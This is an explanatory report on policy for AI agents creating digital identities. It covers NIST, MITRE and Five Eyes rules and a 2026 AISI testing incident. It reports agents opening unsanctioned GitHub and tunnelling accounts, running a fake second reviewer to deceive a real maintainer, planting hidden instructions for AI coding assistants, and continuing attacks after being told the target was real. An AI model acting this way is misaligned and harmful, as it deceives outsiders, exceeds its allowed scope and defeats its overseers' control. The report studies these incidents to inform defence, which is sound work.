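# Security policy for AI systems that create new digital identities

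## What it means for an AI system to create a digital identity

A digital identity is a record that a computer system uses to tell one actor from another. People have them, and so do printers, backup programs and web servers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Security practice normally requires an accountable person to approve a new identity before it is created. AI agents make this rule harder to enforce. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with limited human supervision. It can use these tools to open an account, generate a key, or start a second agent that needs its own identity.

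### The basic vocabulary

Official definitions of identity differ. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, defines a digital identity as a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context. A subject can in general be a device or software, but those guidelines use the word only for natural persons. ISO/IEC's *IT Security and Privacy* (2024), the final draft of an international standard, defines an identity more loosely, as any set of attributes related to an entity. It requires only the identifier, such as an email address or a membership number, to be unique, so one entity can have several identities and several entities can share one.

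An account is a digital identity held at a particular system, with permissions and settings attached. A credential is what an actor presents to prove an identity, such as a password, key, certificate, or token. A token is a piece of data, often short-lived, that a system issues and later accepts as proof. Usage varies, and under one official definition in NIST's *credential* entry, the word refers only to the object that binds an identity to such a password or key. An identity can also exist without credentials. For example, the agent identities in the company directory that Microsoft sells have none, and the template behind each identity obtains tokens on its behalf.

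A principal is any actor, human or software, to which a system can grant permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, therefore calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Each new principal can accumulate permissions, and logs will record actions under its name.

AWS's *How IAM works*, a guide to access control in Amazon's cloud, describes a typical way these parts fit together. A person or program first proves who it is (authentication) by presenting credentials, which the system matches to a principal it trusts. When the principal asks to act on a resource, the system checks the relevant policies to decide whether to allow the action (authorisation). AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it, and an explicit refusal in any policy overrides every permission.

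A policy can allow the action CreateUser, just as it can allow DeleteUser or UpdateUser. Technically, then, creating an identity is a request like any other, and any principal with the permission can make it. The system checks the principal, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the time and the network address. It does not check whether a person or a model chose to make the request, so a successful request is poor evidence that anybody wanted the identity to exist.

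### Creating, receiving, borrowing, and adding a key

In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, enrolment follows a fixed order. The provider checks the applicant's evidence, enrols the applicant, creates a unique account, and then registers one or more passwords or keys to it. The record begins to exist when the provider creates the account. An agent creates an identity when its action causes that step, even if a website's software writes the entry.

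An agent can also receive an identity that someone else issued. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, sets up a default identity for a project when a developer builds the first agent in it. All unpublished agents in the project share that identity, and publishing an agent gives it a separate one. The agent does nothing to create either identity.

Very often an agent creates no new identity and borrows a person's login instead. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this impersonation because the outside system cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's. South prefers delegation, in which the agent acts with some of the user's authority and its token names both of them. Practice lags well behind. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as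 principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others let them inherit human credentials. Having too few identities is also a security problem, and the arguments against letting agents create identities do not rule out giving agents identities of their own.

Adding a second key to an existing account, which NIST calls authenticator binding, does not change the number of identities. The public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE also treats this separately from creating an account. It has one entry for *Create Account* and another for *Account Manipulation*, which covers intruders who add their own keys to a legitimate cloud account. Intruders may use either technique to keep their access, but an administrator who compares this week's list of accounts with last week's will find a new account and miss a new key. A policy on identity creation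 therefore also needs a rule on adding credentials. Otherwise, an agent barred from creating accounts can get much of the same effect by adding keys to existing ones.

### Three places where creation happens

Identities that an AI system creates are easiest to manage in the organisation's own directory or cloud, where the organisation holds the record, sets the permissions and keeps the log. Microsoft's directory records the creation of every agent identity in its audit log, and Microsoft advises administrators to subscribe to those entries.

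When an agent opens an account at an outside service, such as an email provider or a software vendor with a free trial, the service holds the record. The agent's organisation may never learn that the account exists, and the service may not know that an agent opened it, although some schemes would have the agent present a signed statement of who is responsible for it. Some technical services let software register itself. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, relied for this on dynamic client registration, which let any program register with a server and obtain credentials. South describes the resulting large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to a developer, an organisation or any other accountable party, as a critical flaw.

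An AI system can also create identities inside a multi-agent system, where one agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its task. These identities are harder to count. Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of the model (the trained artefact), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy) and the delegated grant (what some person or organisation has authorised it to do). A single configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. An agent that starts ten copies of itself adds ten workloads but no new model. It also adds ten principals if each copy has a name to which permissions can attach. If all ten work under the parent's account, it adds no principals, and the log will show all their activity under a single actor.

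### Who made the decision

An AI system creates an identity autonomously, in the useful sense, when the decision to create it first appears in the model's output during the task, and was not already in a person's instruction, in code or in a rule. This test applies the same idea as South's definition of an agent, which rests on "decisions" made at inference time, that is, while the model is running. It need not involve any claim about minds. Defining "autonomous" as "without a human at the keyboard" is less useful because it would include most accounts in a modern cloud, which scripts have created for years.

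AI systems can be involved in creating an identity to different degrees. At the low end, a person creates the identity, as when an administrator fills in a form. At the next level, the agent proposes an identity and a person approves it. South describes one way to implement this, in which the request goes to the person's own device while the agent waits or continues other work. South also warns that people who face thousands of such requests begin to approve them by reflex, which makes the approval a formality.

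Under a standing rule, somebody decides in advance that identities of a certain kind may be created within certain limits, and nobody reviews each one. Microsoft's directory has such a rule built in. An administrator or developer sets up a template, called a "blueprint", and Microsoft has them assign it an owner and a sponsor. A sponsor is the named person who answers for a non-human identity. Once the blueprint is active in the organisation's directory, it automatically has the right to create up to 250 agent identities. Administrators cannot withdraw that right on its own; they have to disable or remove the blueprint. The right to create full user accounts for agents is separate, and an administrator must grant it.

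In the most autonomous case, the agent itself decides to create an identity. *AI Agents* (Dern, 2025), written for the identity-security vendor Oasis Security, gives a hypothetical example. A company uses an agent to reduce its cloud costs, and the developers mistakenly give it permission to change access policies as well. When the agent reaches a machine it isn't allowed to access, it creates a new service principal (Microsoft's term for an identity used by software), uses it to finish the job, and leaves it in place. Oasis has a product to sell, but the mechanism in the example is ordinary.

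Dern's example also exposes a weakness in the range. The directory allowed the request, so the agent had authorisation in Saltzer and Schroeder's technical sense, where to authorise is to grant a principal access. If every permission counts as a standing rule, no successful creation is autonomous. A standing rule therefore has to be more than a permission. Somebody with the authority to do so must have decided that identities of this kind may exist. A permission that results from a misconfiguration does not qualify.

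It is harder to say whether a default setting counts as authorisation. An employee who signs in to another company's agent for the first time may see a consent page, and accepting it adds the agent to the directory with the same automatic right to create identities. It would be a stretch to say that the employee authorised 250 identities. An administrator who knew of the limit and chose to let staff consent did authorise them, in the relevant sense. If nobody in the organisation considered the question, the only basis for creating the identities is the vendor's setting.

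On that reading, autonomous identity creation means that an AI system itself decides to create a new identity, without authorisation from a person or a standing rule.

### Five test cases

When a deployment script runs as written and creates a service account (an account for software), the person who wrote or approved the script decided to create that identity, even if an AI agent ran the script. This changes if the agent also wrote the script and nobody reviewed it, because the choice to create the account first appeared in the model's output.

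An agent that opens a trial account to finish a task comes close to a pure case of an AI system creating an identity on its own initiative. It creates one identity at an outside service and quite possibly a second, a new mailbox, since a trial usually requires an email address. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* already describes creating new mailboxes to exploit free trial periods. The user asked for the task but didn't mention an account. If the task was to compare three software products, the agent could have read their public documentation or checked with the user first, so signing up was its own choice, even though the user wanted the result. If the user had written "register wherever you need to", the sign-up would have fallen under a standing rule, though a rather careless one.

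An agent that requests a one-hour token usually creates no identity. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* guide defines a role as an identity that provides temporary credentials to whoever may assume it, so the agent is using an identity that a person had already set up. But if the token introduces a sub-agent under its own name, to which other systems can grant permissions, the sub-agent is a new principal. This is true even if it exists for only an hour, and software can do a lot in that time. Standards bodies have not settled how to treat such cases. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether the data that identify an agent should last only for a task or stay fixed.

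Some cloud resources come with an identity by default. On Google Cloud, switching on the service that rents out virtual machines adds a service account to the project, and new machines normally run under that account rather than each getting a new one. Microsoft's *Explore managed identities* describes a variant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in which the identity belongs to a single resource and is deleted with it. In both designs, the provider wrote the rule that creates the identity. Suppose an agent switches on Google's service to run a calculation. The agent chose the machine, and the identity was a side effect. If a person with authority had allowed agents to switch on such services, knowing that identities come with them, a standing rule covers the case. Otherwise, neither a person nor, in any useful sense, the agent decided to create the identity, and this is the example that fits the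 definition worst.

Finally, an agent may post under an invented person's name. The name alone is not a new identity in the sense used here. If the agent only changes the display name on an existing account, the service still recognises the same actor, now under a false name. (The persona might count under the looser ISO/IEC definition, which accepts any set of attributes.) If the agent registers an account for the invented person, it creates an identity, and a persona with accounts on four sites has four identities. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* covers both fictitious personas and those that impersonate real people. If a marketing manager ordered the persona, its creation was not autonomous, but it was still deceptive. The organisation's approval determines who is responsible for an account, but it doesn't show whether the service and its other users would have agreed to it.

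Agents have already opened accounts that nobody asked for. When an agent reaches a sign-up page or lacks a permission halfway through a task, it can stop, ask a person, rely on a rule someone wrote in advance, or create the identity and continue. The policy question is when, if ever, the agent may create the identity.

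## Accounts that AI agents opened without being asked

The best-documented case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well several models could break into computer networks. Over four days, some of the agents opened accounts, without being asked, at outside services including GitHub, where programmers publish and review open-source code. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report* and a longer technical paper.

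### The exercise

AISI tests hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data called a flag. This exercise compared a new range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments, and the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

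AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block misuse for hacking. AISI does this to measure the most a model can do, and the public cannot use these models without the filters.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the limits of the exercise. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 across nine runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The total includes deceptive emails and network tunnels as well as accounts, so not every action was a case of identity creation.

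### What the GitHub accounts were for

The agent behind that long effort was looking for a way into the range when it found a real GitHub project. Neither the project nor its maintainer, the developer who decides which changes go in, had anything to do with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the range's network records, so the agent treated the project as connected to the range. It chose a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the target is expected to install.

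The agent needed a GitHub account to propose a change, so it opened one and submitted its code as a bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, looked at the change and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent altered the code to hide the evidence, argued with Demir and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It also posted from a second account under another invented name, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

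Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced parts of the technical paper on his blog, includes a summary of the model's reasoning at this point. The model planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

The second account gave the agent no useful permission that the first one lacked. It was useful only because it looked like another person, though its opinion added nothing because the same agent ran both accounts. The two accounts nearly persuaded Demir, who told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent and that they made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, with some help from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and confirmed that he had been right. The agent briefly had access to that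 environment during the tests. The maintainer closed the request.

Besides opening the two GitHub accounts, the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under made-up names, sent them files, and planted hidden instructions meant for AI coding assistants. AISI says that when the code was challenged, the agent also considered continuing under a new identity. Only the GitHub accounts and any new mailboxes count as new identities. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours, so the agent kept its personas going for more than a day.

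GitHub's defences caught some of the activity. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended an agent's account after the agent created several malicious repositories (project folders), and that the agent then appealed the suspension.

### Accounts that other agents picked up

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found the messages and reused them both. The accounts remained usable after the run that created them ended, which is a large part of why it is difficult to revoke what agents leave behind.

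OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and used it to check whether a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub. When models from different companies share an account, no one can tell from the service's logs which company's model did what.

GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside providers of DNS, which turns names into network addresses, and tunnelling, which makes a machine inside a closed network reachable from the internet. In its second unsanctioned action, the model used a public tunnelling service to expose a server carrying attack code for a program on the range. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system queried the server. AISI classed both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range, and because the task did not require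 them.

These registrations are much less dramatic than the GitHub incident, but they are probably more useful for designing a policy on identity creation. OpenAI mentions no invented reviewer and no attempt to win anyone's trust. The agent was trying to use a network service that required an account, so it registered. Agents doing legitimate work will often meet the same requirement.

The accounts count as autonomous identity creation because nobody at AISI had decided that the agents could hold identities at outside services. The setup could be read as implicit authorisation, since AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts attacking a network, gave them the open internet and ruled out only a few named systems, and real attackers routinely open false accounts. But AISI meant the agents to stay within the simulated network, and a missing prohibition is not a standing rule, for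 the same reason that a misconfigured permission is not one. The agents did not, however, defy an instruction about accounts, because AISI had not given one.

### Detection and aftermath

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had not noticed the accounts. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

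By then the activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Checking its own directory would not have helped, because GitHub and the network providers held the account records. Demir, who was not involved in the evaluation, had spotted the malware while the agent was still running.

AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left on the site and told the users concerned. AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations and a review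 of how AISI designs them, and said that most testing could resume.

AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, review the incident. In the autumn it was sharing transcripts with METR for the review, but no review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR has an agreement to investigate incidents at Anthropic, but Anthropic says the agreement covers a separate group of cases. The public record therefore comes mostly from the institute that ran the test and the companies that built the models.

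Demir had no connection with AISI and described the same exchange from the other side, which makes it hard to believe that this incident was a stunt. Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were staged to show off powerful new products, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43.

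### Why the agents did it

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish a hard task and kept looking for other routes after the obvious ones failed. AISI made this worse by mistakenly giving some agents on one range the prompt for the other, which led them to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This mistake cannot be the whole cause, because agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside the limits.

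AISI also points to the open internet access and the lack of an explicit ban on deceiving people or acting against outside systems. It had not thought one necessary for models whose training is supposed to cover this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said the companies involved had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no filters. The settings did make the attacks possible, but they don't explain why five other models stayed within the limits under the same settings.

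AISI's main caveat in August was that it could not tell whether the agent had recognised its targets as real people, since the model's reasoning contained evidence for both possibilities. If the agent thought GitHub was part of the simulation, opening the accounts would look more like making moves in a game.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued from there while another program faked the results of its actions. In separate trials, the researchers asked it directly about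 the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued attacking in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when questioned, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked.

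Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would be just as likely to have one. Every argument that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that rewarding finished tasks in training may encourage it, though they describe their evidence about training as indirect.

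The replay weakens the idea that an honest misunderstanding explains the incident, since correcting the misunderstanding changed the model's answers but mostly did not change what it did. However, the replay does not settle what the model believed in July, and it began after the agent had already opened its account. If an organisation lets an agent judge for itself whether a sign-up is acceptable, the model may answer correctly when questioned and still open the account while working on a task.

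### Cases outside AISI's tests

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a permanent account on an internal OpenAI service before they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on OpenAI's own investigation.

That, too, happened in a research environment. There is much less evidence from ordinary use. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. Posta wasn't sure what else it had touched.

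The story is plausible but poorly sourced. It appears in an article about a product that Solo.io built to supervise such agents, so the company has a reason to tell it, and the article includes no logs, date or second witness. It is also unclear whether the agent created an identity. Signing up for services could mean opening a new AWS account or turning on extra services in an account Posta already had. The second would be an unwanted purchase that perhaps created some default identities.

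Plushcap, summarising a post by the security company Socket, describes the GitHub user "Kai Gritun" as an autonomous AI agent that does not disclose on GitHub that it is one. Within two weeks of the account's creation, it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects. Several were accepted into major projects, and the agent then cited them as credentials when it wrote to maintainers offering paid services. The summary does not establish whether the agent opened the account itself or a person opened it and handed it over. The first would be a clear example of autonomous creation in ordinary use, while the second would be a different problem, an undisclosed agent operating under a false name. Plushcap also compares the agent's approach to earlier attacks in which somebody built up trust to gain malicious access later, but it reports no malicious code.

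### Capability and frequency

The AISI incident is enough to show that an agent can open working accounts at services meant for people and run two of them as separate people in one conversation, well enough to make a careful human doubt himself. This capability is recent. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves. The best models of that time could rent cloud computers but struggled with some services' identity checks.

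The July incident does not show that agents can now pass those stricter checks, because GitHub does not ask new users to prove their legal identity. Ordinary sign-up controls do stop some attempts, but only until a model learns to get past them. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack there, the reasons it gave in its reasoning text were mostly practical. In one excerpt, it failed to get either an email address or a GitHub account. Opus 5 and several other models more often stopped because the attack was harmful or out of scope.

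Those simulations also come closest to measuring how often this happens. Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs. It went on to influence a human reviewer in only 11, perhaps because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. The rates for the final step, trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, were 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four models were at 1% or below.

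These figures don't apply to office work, because they measure what models do when they are stuck on an attack. Each scenario was a hacking challenge that opened with a record of failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models have low rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

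The nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 in the original incident come to about 21%, but that rate isn't reliable either, because the runs influenced each other. Later agents found the accounts and messages that an earlier one had left.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's own testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

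Anthropic was searching for incidents as serious as a break-in, and such a search could miss an agent that quietly registers for a free trial. Unrequested accounts may therefore be more common than the result suggests. The transcripts also came from Anthropic's internal work, not from customers' use. AISI says it has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But in ordinary use, neither the service nor the agent's owner is well placed to notice such an account, so how often agents open them is unknown.

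## Why security rules demand an approver and an owner for every account

Any account that an AI agent opens unasked breaks a rule much older than AI agents. The most detailed version is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually cited as SP 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies have to follow and many companies choose to. Each entry, called a control, has blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as who approves an account and how often somebody reviews it. The relevant controls are AC-2 (account management), AC-5 (separation of duties) and IA-4 (identifier management). NIST wrote them for people and ordinary software, and they don't mention AI.

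### What NIST requires from creation to removal

Under AC-2, an organisation first decides which types of account it allows and prohibits. NIST's examples of account types include service accounts, so the rule covers software as well as staff. The organisation also assigns account managers and specifies who may use each account and with what privileges. People or roles it designates must then approve every request to create an account. In Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2 Account Management*, which uses an older wording of the control, the approver is an official called the Primary Custodian, and each person gets a unique login "for accountability purposes".

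IA-4 covers identifiers, the names or numbers a system uses to refer to an actor. It requires someone in a designated role to authorise an identifier before the organisation assigns it to an individual, group, role, service or device. An AI agent would most naturally count as a service. The two controls overlap because an account normally comes with an identifier, but IA-4 also covers a name issued without an account, such as a certificate that introduces a new sub-agent.

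AC-5 is less direct because it does not mention creating accounts. It requires organisations to identify duties that one person should not hold together, and to set permissions so that nobody does. Commonly, for example, whoever grants access should not also control the logs. An agent that decides it needs an account, creates it and then uses it has acted as requester, approver and user. A related control on least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs, is more specific. NIST counts "establishing system accounts" among the privileged functions that ordinary users must not be able to perform. The system should therefore refuse a request to create an account from an agent without administrative rights. In the hypothetical cloud-cost example from Oasis Security, the agent succeeded only because its developers had given it too much access.

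The organisation must monitor each account in use and review it at set intervals. Optional additions to AC-2 include alerts for unusual use, such as logins at odd hours or from unexpected places. NIST also asks organisations to consider how shared accounts reduce accountability before allowing them.

The organisation must tell account managers within a set time when an account is no longer needed, or when its user leaves or changes jobs. Another addition to AC-2 requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, are inactive, violate policy or no longer belong to a user. IA-4 then bars reuse of the identifier for a set period, so that a new user doesn't inherit the previous user's log entries or leftover permissions.

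Several of these triggers are personnel events. When an employee resigns, the personnel department tells the IT department, and AC-2 requires the two to coordinate their processes. No department sends a notice when an agent finishes a task. The rules on expiry and inactivity still work for agents' accounts, because a computer can apply them without knowing whose account it is.

AC-2 does not require a person to look at every account. One optional addition, called dynamic account management, lets running systems automatically create accounts for "entities that were previously unknown". The organisation must first set up trust relationships, business rules and ways for the appropriate authorities to validate permissions. This is a standing rule in the sense used earlier. NIST therefore allows a script or an agent to create accounts, as long as someone with authority has provided for them.

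### Why a new account looks like a break-in

An intruder who gets in with a stolen password loses access when the owner changes it, unless the intruder has already created a second account. MITRE therefore lists *Create Account* (T1136 in its ATT&CK catalogue) as a technique for persistence, meaning keeping access to a system. During the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the hacking group Sandworm added a login to a database server. Salt Typhoon added users to network devices by editing the files that list each device's users, and Scattered Spider creates new user identities inside the organisations it breaks into. MITRE also records that LAPSUS$ created accounts with global administrator rights in its victims' cloud systems.

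Some intruders make little effort to disguise the accounts they create. The LockBit 2.0 ransomware, for example, has created accounts with names as simple as "a". More careful intruders may create cloud accounts with access to only a few services, which MITRE notes are less likely to attract attention.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for T1136* (2025) advises defenders of Windows systems to start with event 4720, which the system logs when it creates a user account, and to combine it with a record of which program ran and under whose login. It also advises them to watch for commands such as "net user" and "useradd". An agent with access to a command line would use the same commands to create accounts. If it runs under a developer's login and creates an account at three in the morning, the security team has almost no way to tell from the event alone whether the agent or an intruder did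 it.

Administrators create accounts every working day, so a new account is weak evidence of an attack. It becomes suspicious when nobody can find a request for it, so approval records help detect attacks as well as administer accounts. *T1136 Create Account Mappings*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE, lists AC-2 among the controls that protect against attackers creating accounts. The Center's *T1136 Create Account* adds that a current inventory of permitted identities may help to flag unauthorised ones.

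If agents regularly create accounts that nobody approved, the security team has to investigate each one or learn to ignore them. If the team ignores them, an intruder who creates an account is more likely to go unnoticed. This is a prediction from how alerts work, and none of the incidents described so far involved it, but investigating the accounts would certainly take staff time.

MITRE's main preventive advice is to limit how many accounts can create other accounts and to keep the most powerful administrator accounts out of everyday work. Running an agent under an administrator's login for routine tasks goes against this advice, even if the agent creates no accounts.

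MITRE's *Establish Accounts* technique (T1585) covers accounts that attackers open at outside services before they attack. In a campaign to steal data held in Salesforce, a widely used customer database, the attackers opened Salesforce trial accounts and used them to register malicious applications. During an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, the attacker opened an account with a legitimate proxy provider, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. MITRE concludes that preventive controls cannot easily stop this technique because it happens outside the target's systems, where the target has little chance of seeing it.

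An organisation has the same difficulty when its agent signs up for an outside service. The service does see the sign-up, which may look like preparation for an attack. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's registrations with tunnelling providers resemble the proxy account in the Mexican case quite closely. The provider would have reason to block both, whatever the agent was trying to do.

### The Five Eyes guidance

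In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies published joint advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Two of the agencies are from the United States, and one each is from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The advice is general and has no legal force, but it is the closest thing to an official position on what identities agents should have.

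The agencies want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a trusted registry of the agents allowed to exist and link each identity in it to an authorised role. It should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Its systems should refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry.

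Under a rule that refuses access to unregistered identities, an agent might still generate a key or start a sub-agent, but the new identity would be useless on the organisation's systems until somebody registered it. This design is sensible because it does not depend on the agent's restraint. It fails if the agent can write to the registry, and it has no effect at an outside service that does not check the registry.

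The agencies also tell organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain records who passed authority to whom. The wording most naturally means that delegation needs approval, an end date and a record. Read literally, however, it would let an agent delegate without approval as long as it set a timer and kept a record. The recommendation is easy to miss because it appears in a list about managing third-party components.

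Even on the stricter reading, a ban on delegation does not cover every new identity, because an agent can open an account at an outside service without passing on any of its own permissions. An agent can also delegate to an existing agent, which creates no new identity.

The agencies do not say anywhere in the document whether an agent may create an account. They mention that some agents can "spawn" sub-agents, and warn that operators cannot always see this happening or follow the resulting chains of delegation. One scenario refers to "sensitive account-management functions", but it describes an attacker misusing a customer-support agent. The examples of actions that should wait for a person's approval are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Signing up for an outside service involves network egress, but so does an ordinary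 web search, and nobody is likely to apply the advice that broadly.

In their general recommendations, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, and that agents should not take high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If creating an account is a privileged function, as NIST classifies it, an agent probably could not do it freely under this advice.

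### How much of the prohibition is written down

The ban on AI agents creating accounts autonomously is an inference from general rules, and none of these documents states it explicitly. It also assumes that an agent cannot be its own approver. SP 800-53 requires designated people or roles to approve new accounts and says that ordinary users must not be able to create them. The Five Eyes agencies say that systems should refuse unregistered agents and keys. MITRE's catalogue describes what attackers do and sets no rules.

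AC-2 requires approval for accounts on an organisation's own systems, so an unapproved account breaks the rule, whoever or whatever created it. The agencies' advice to manage AI security within existing security frameworks supports applying the rule to AI agents. However, AC-2 lets the organisation name "personnel or roles" as approvers and does not require a person to fill the role. A company could therefore appoint a second AI agent to approve the first one's requests and argue that it had followed the text.

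The inference is much weaker for outside services. AC-2 governs accounts on the organisation's own system, so it doesn't cover a trial account at a software vendor. An organisation needs its own policy to forbid such accounts, and the vendor's terms may limit them further.

NIST has slowly started to address agents directly. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys and handle delegated authority, and how they could tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. These are basic questions for anyone writing a rule on new identities. The proposed project would cover agents inside companies and at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

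The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk by one of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still gives its status as "Soliciting Comments", and the listing for Galluzzo's talk still calls the demonstration project "planned". (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write in place of "AI".)

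In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST that draws on the responses, Fisher and Galluzzo say each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If the operator is another system, somebody still has to find the person behind it.

A second NIST project would adapt SP 800-53 itself through "overlays", sets of adjustments that fit the controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the overlay for agents last in a series of five volumes, which NIST expects to finish in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, contains an annotated outline for predictive AI but no overlay for agents.

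The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and other bodies told NIST in a separate consultation. It reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several respondents, including the identity company Okta, wanted agents to have distinct identities that an organisation can revoke at machine speed. Organisations that want a definite rule on account creation before 2027 will have to write their own.

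### The accountability argument

The rules above give requirements and few reasons. The main reason for applying them to agents is an argument about who answers for an account:

1. Every action on a system must be traceable to someone who answers for it.
2. An organisation establishes that link when it creates an identity.
3. An AI agent cannot answer for anything.
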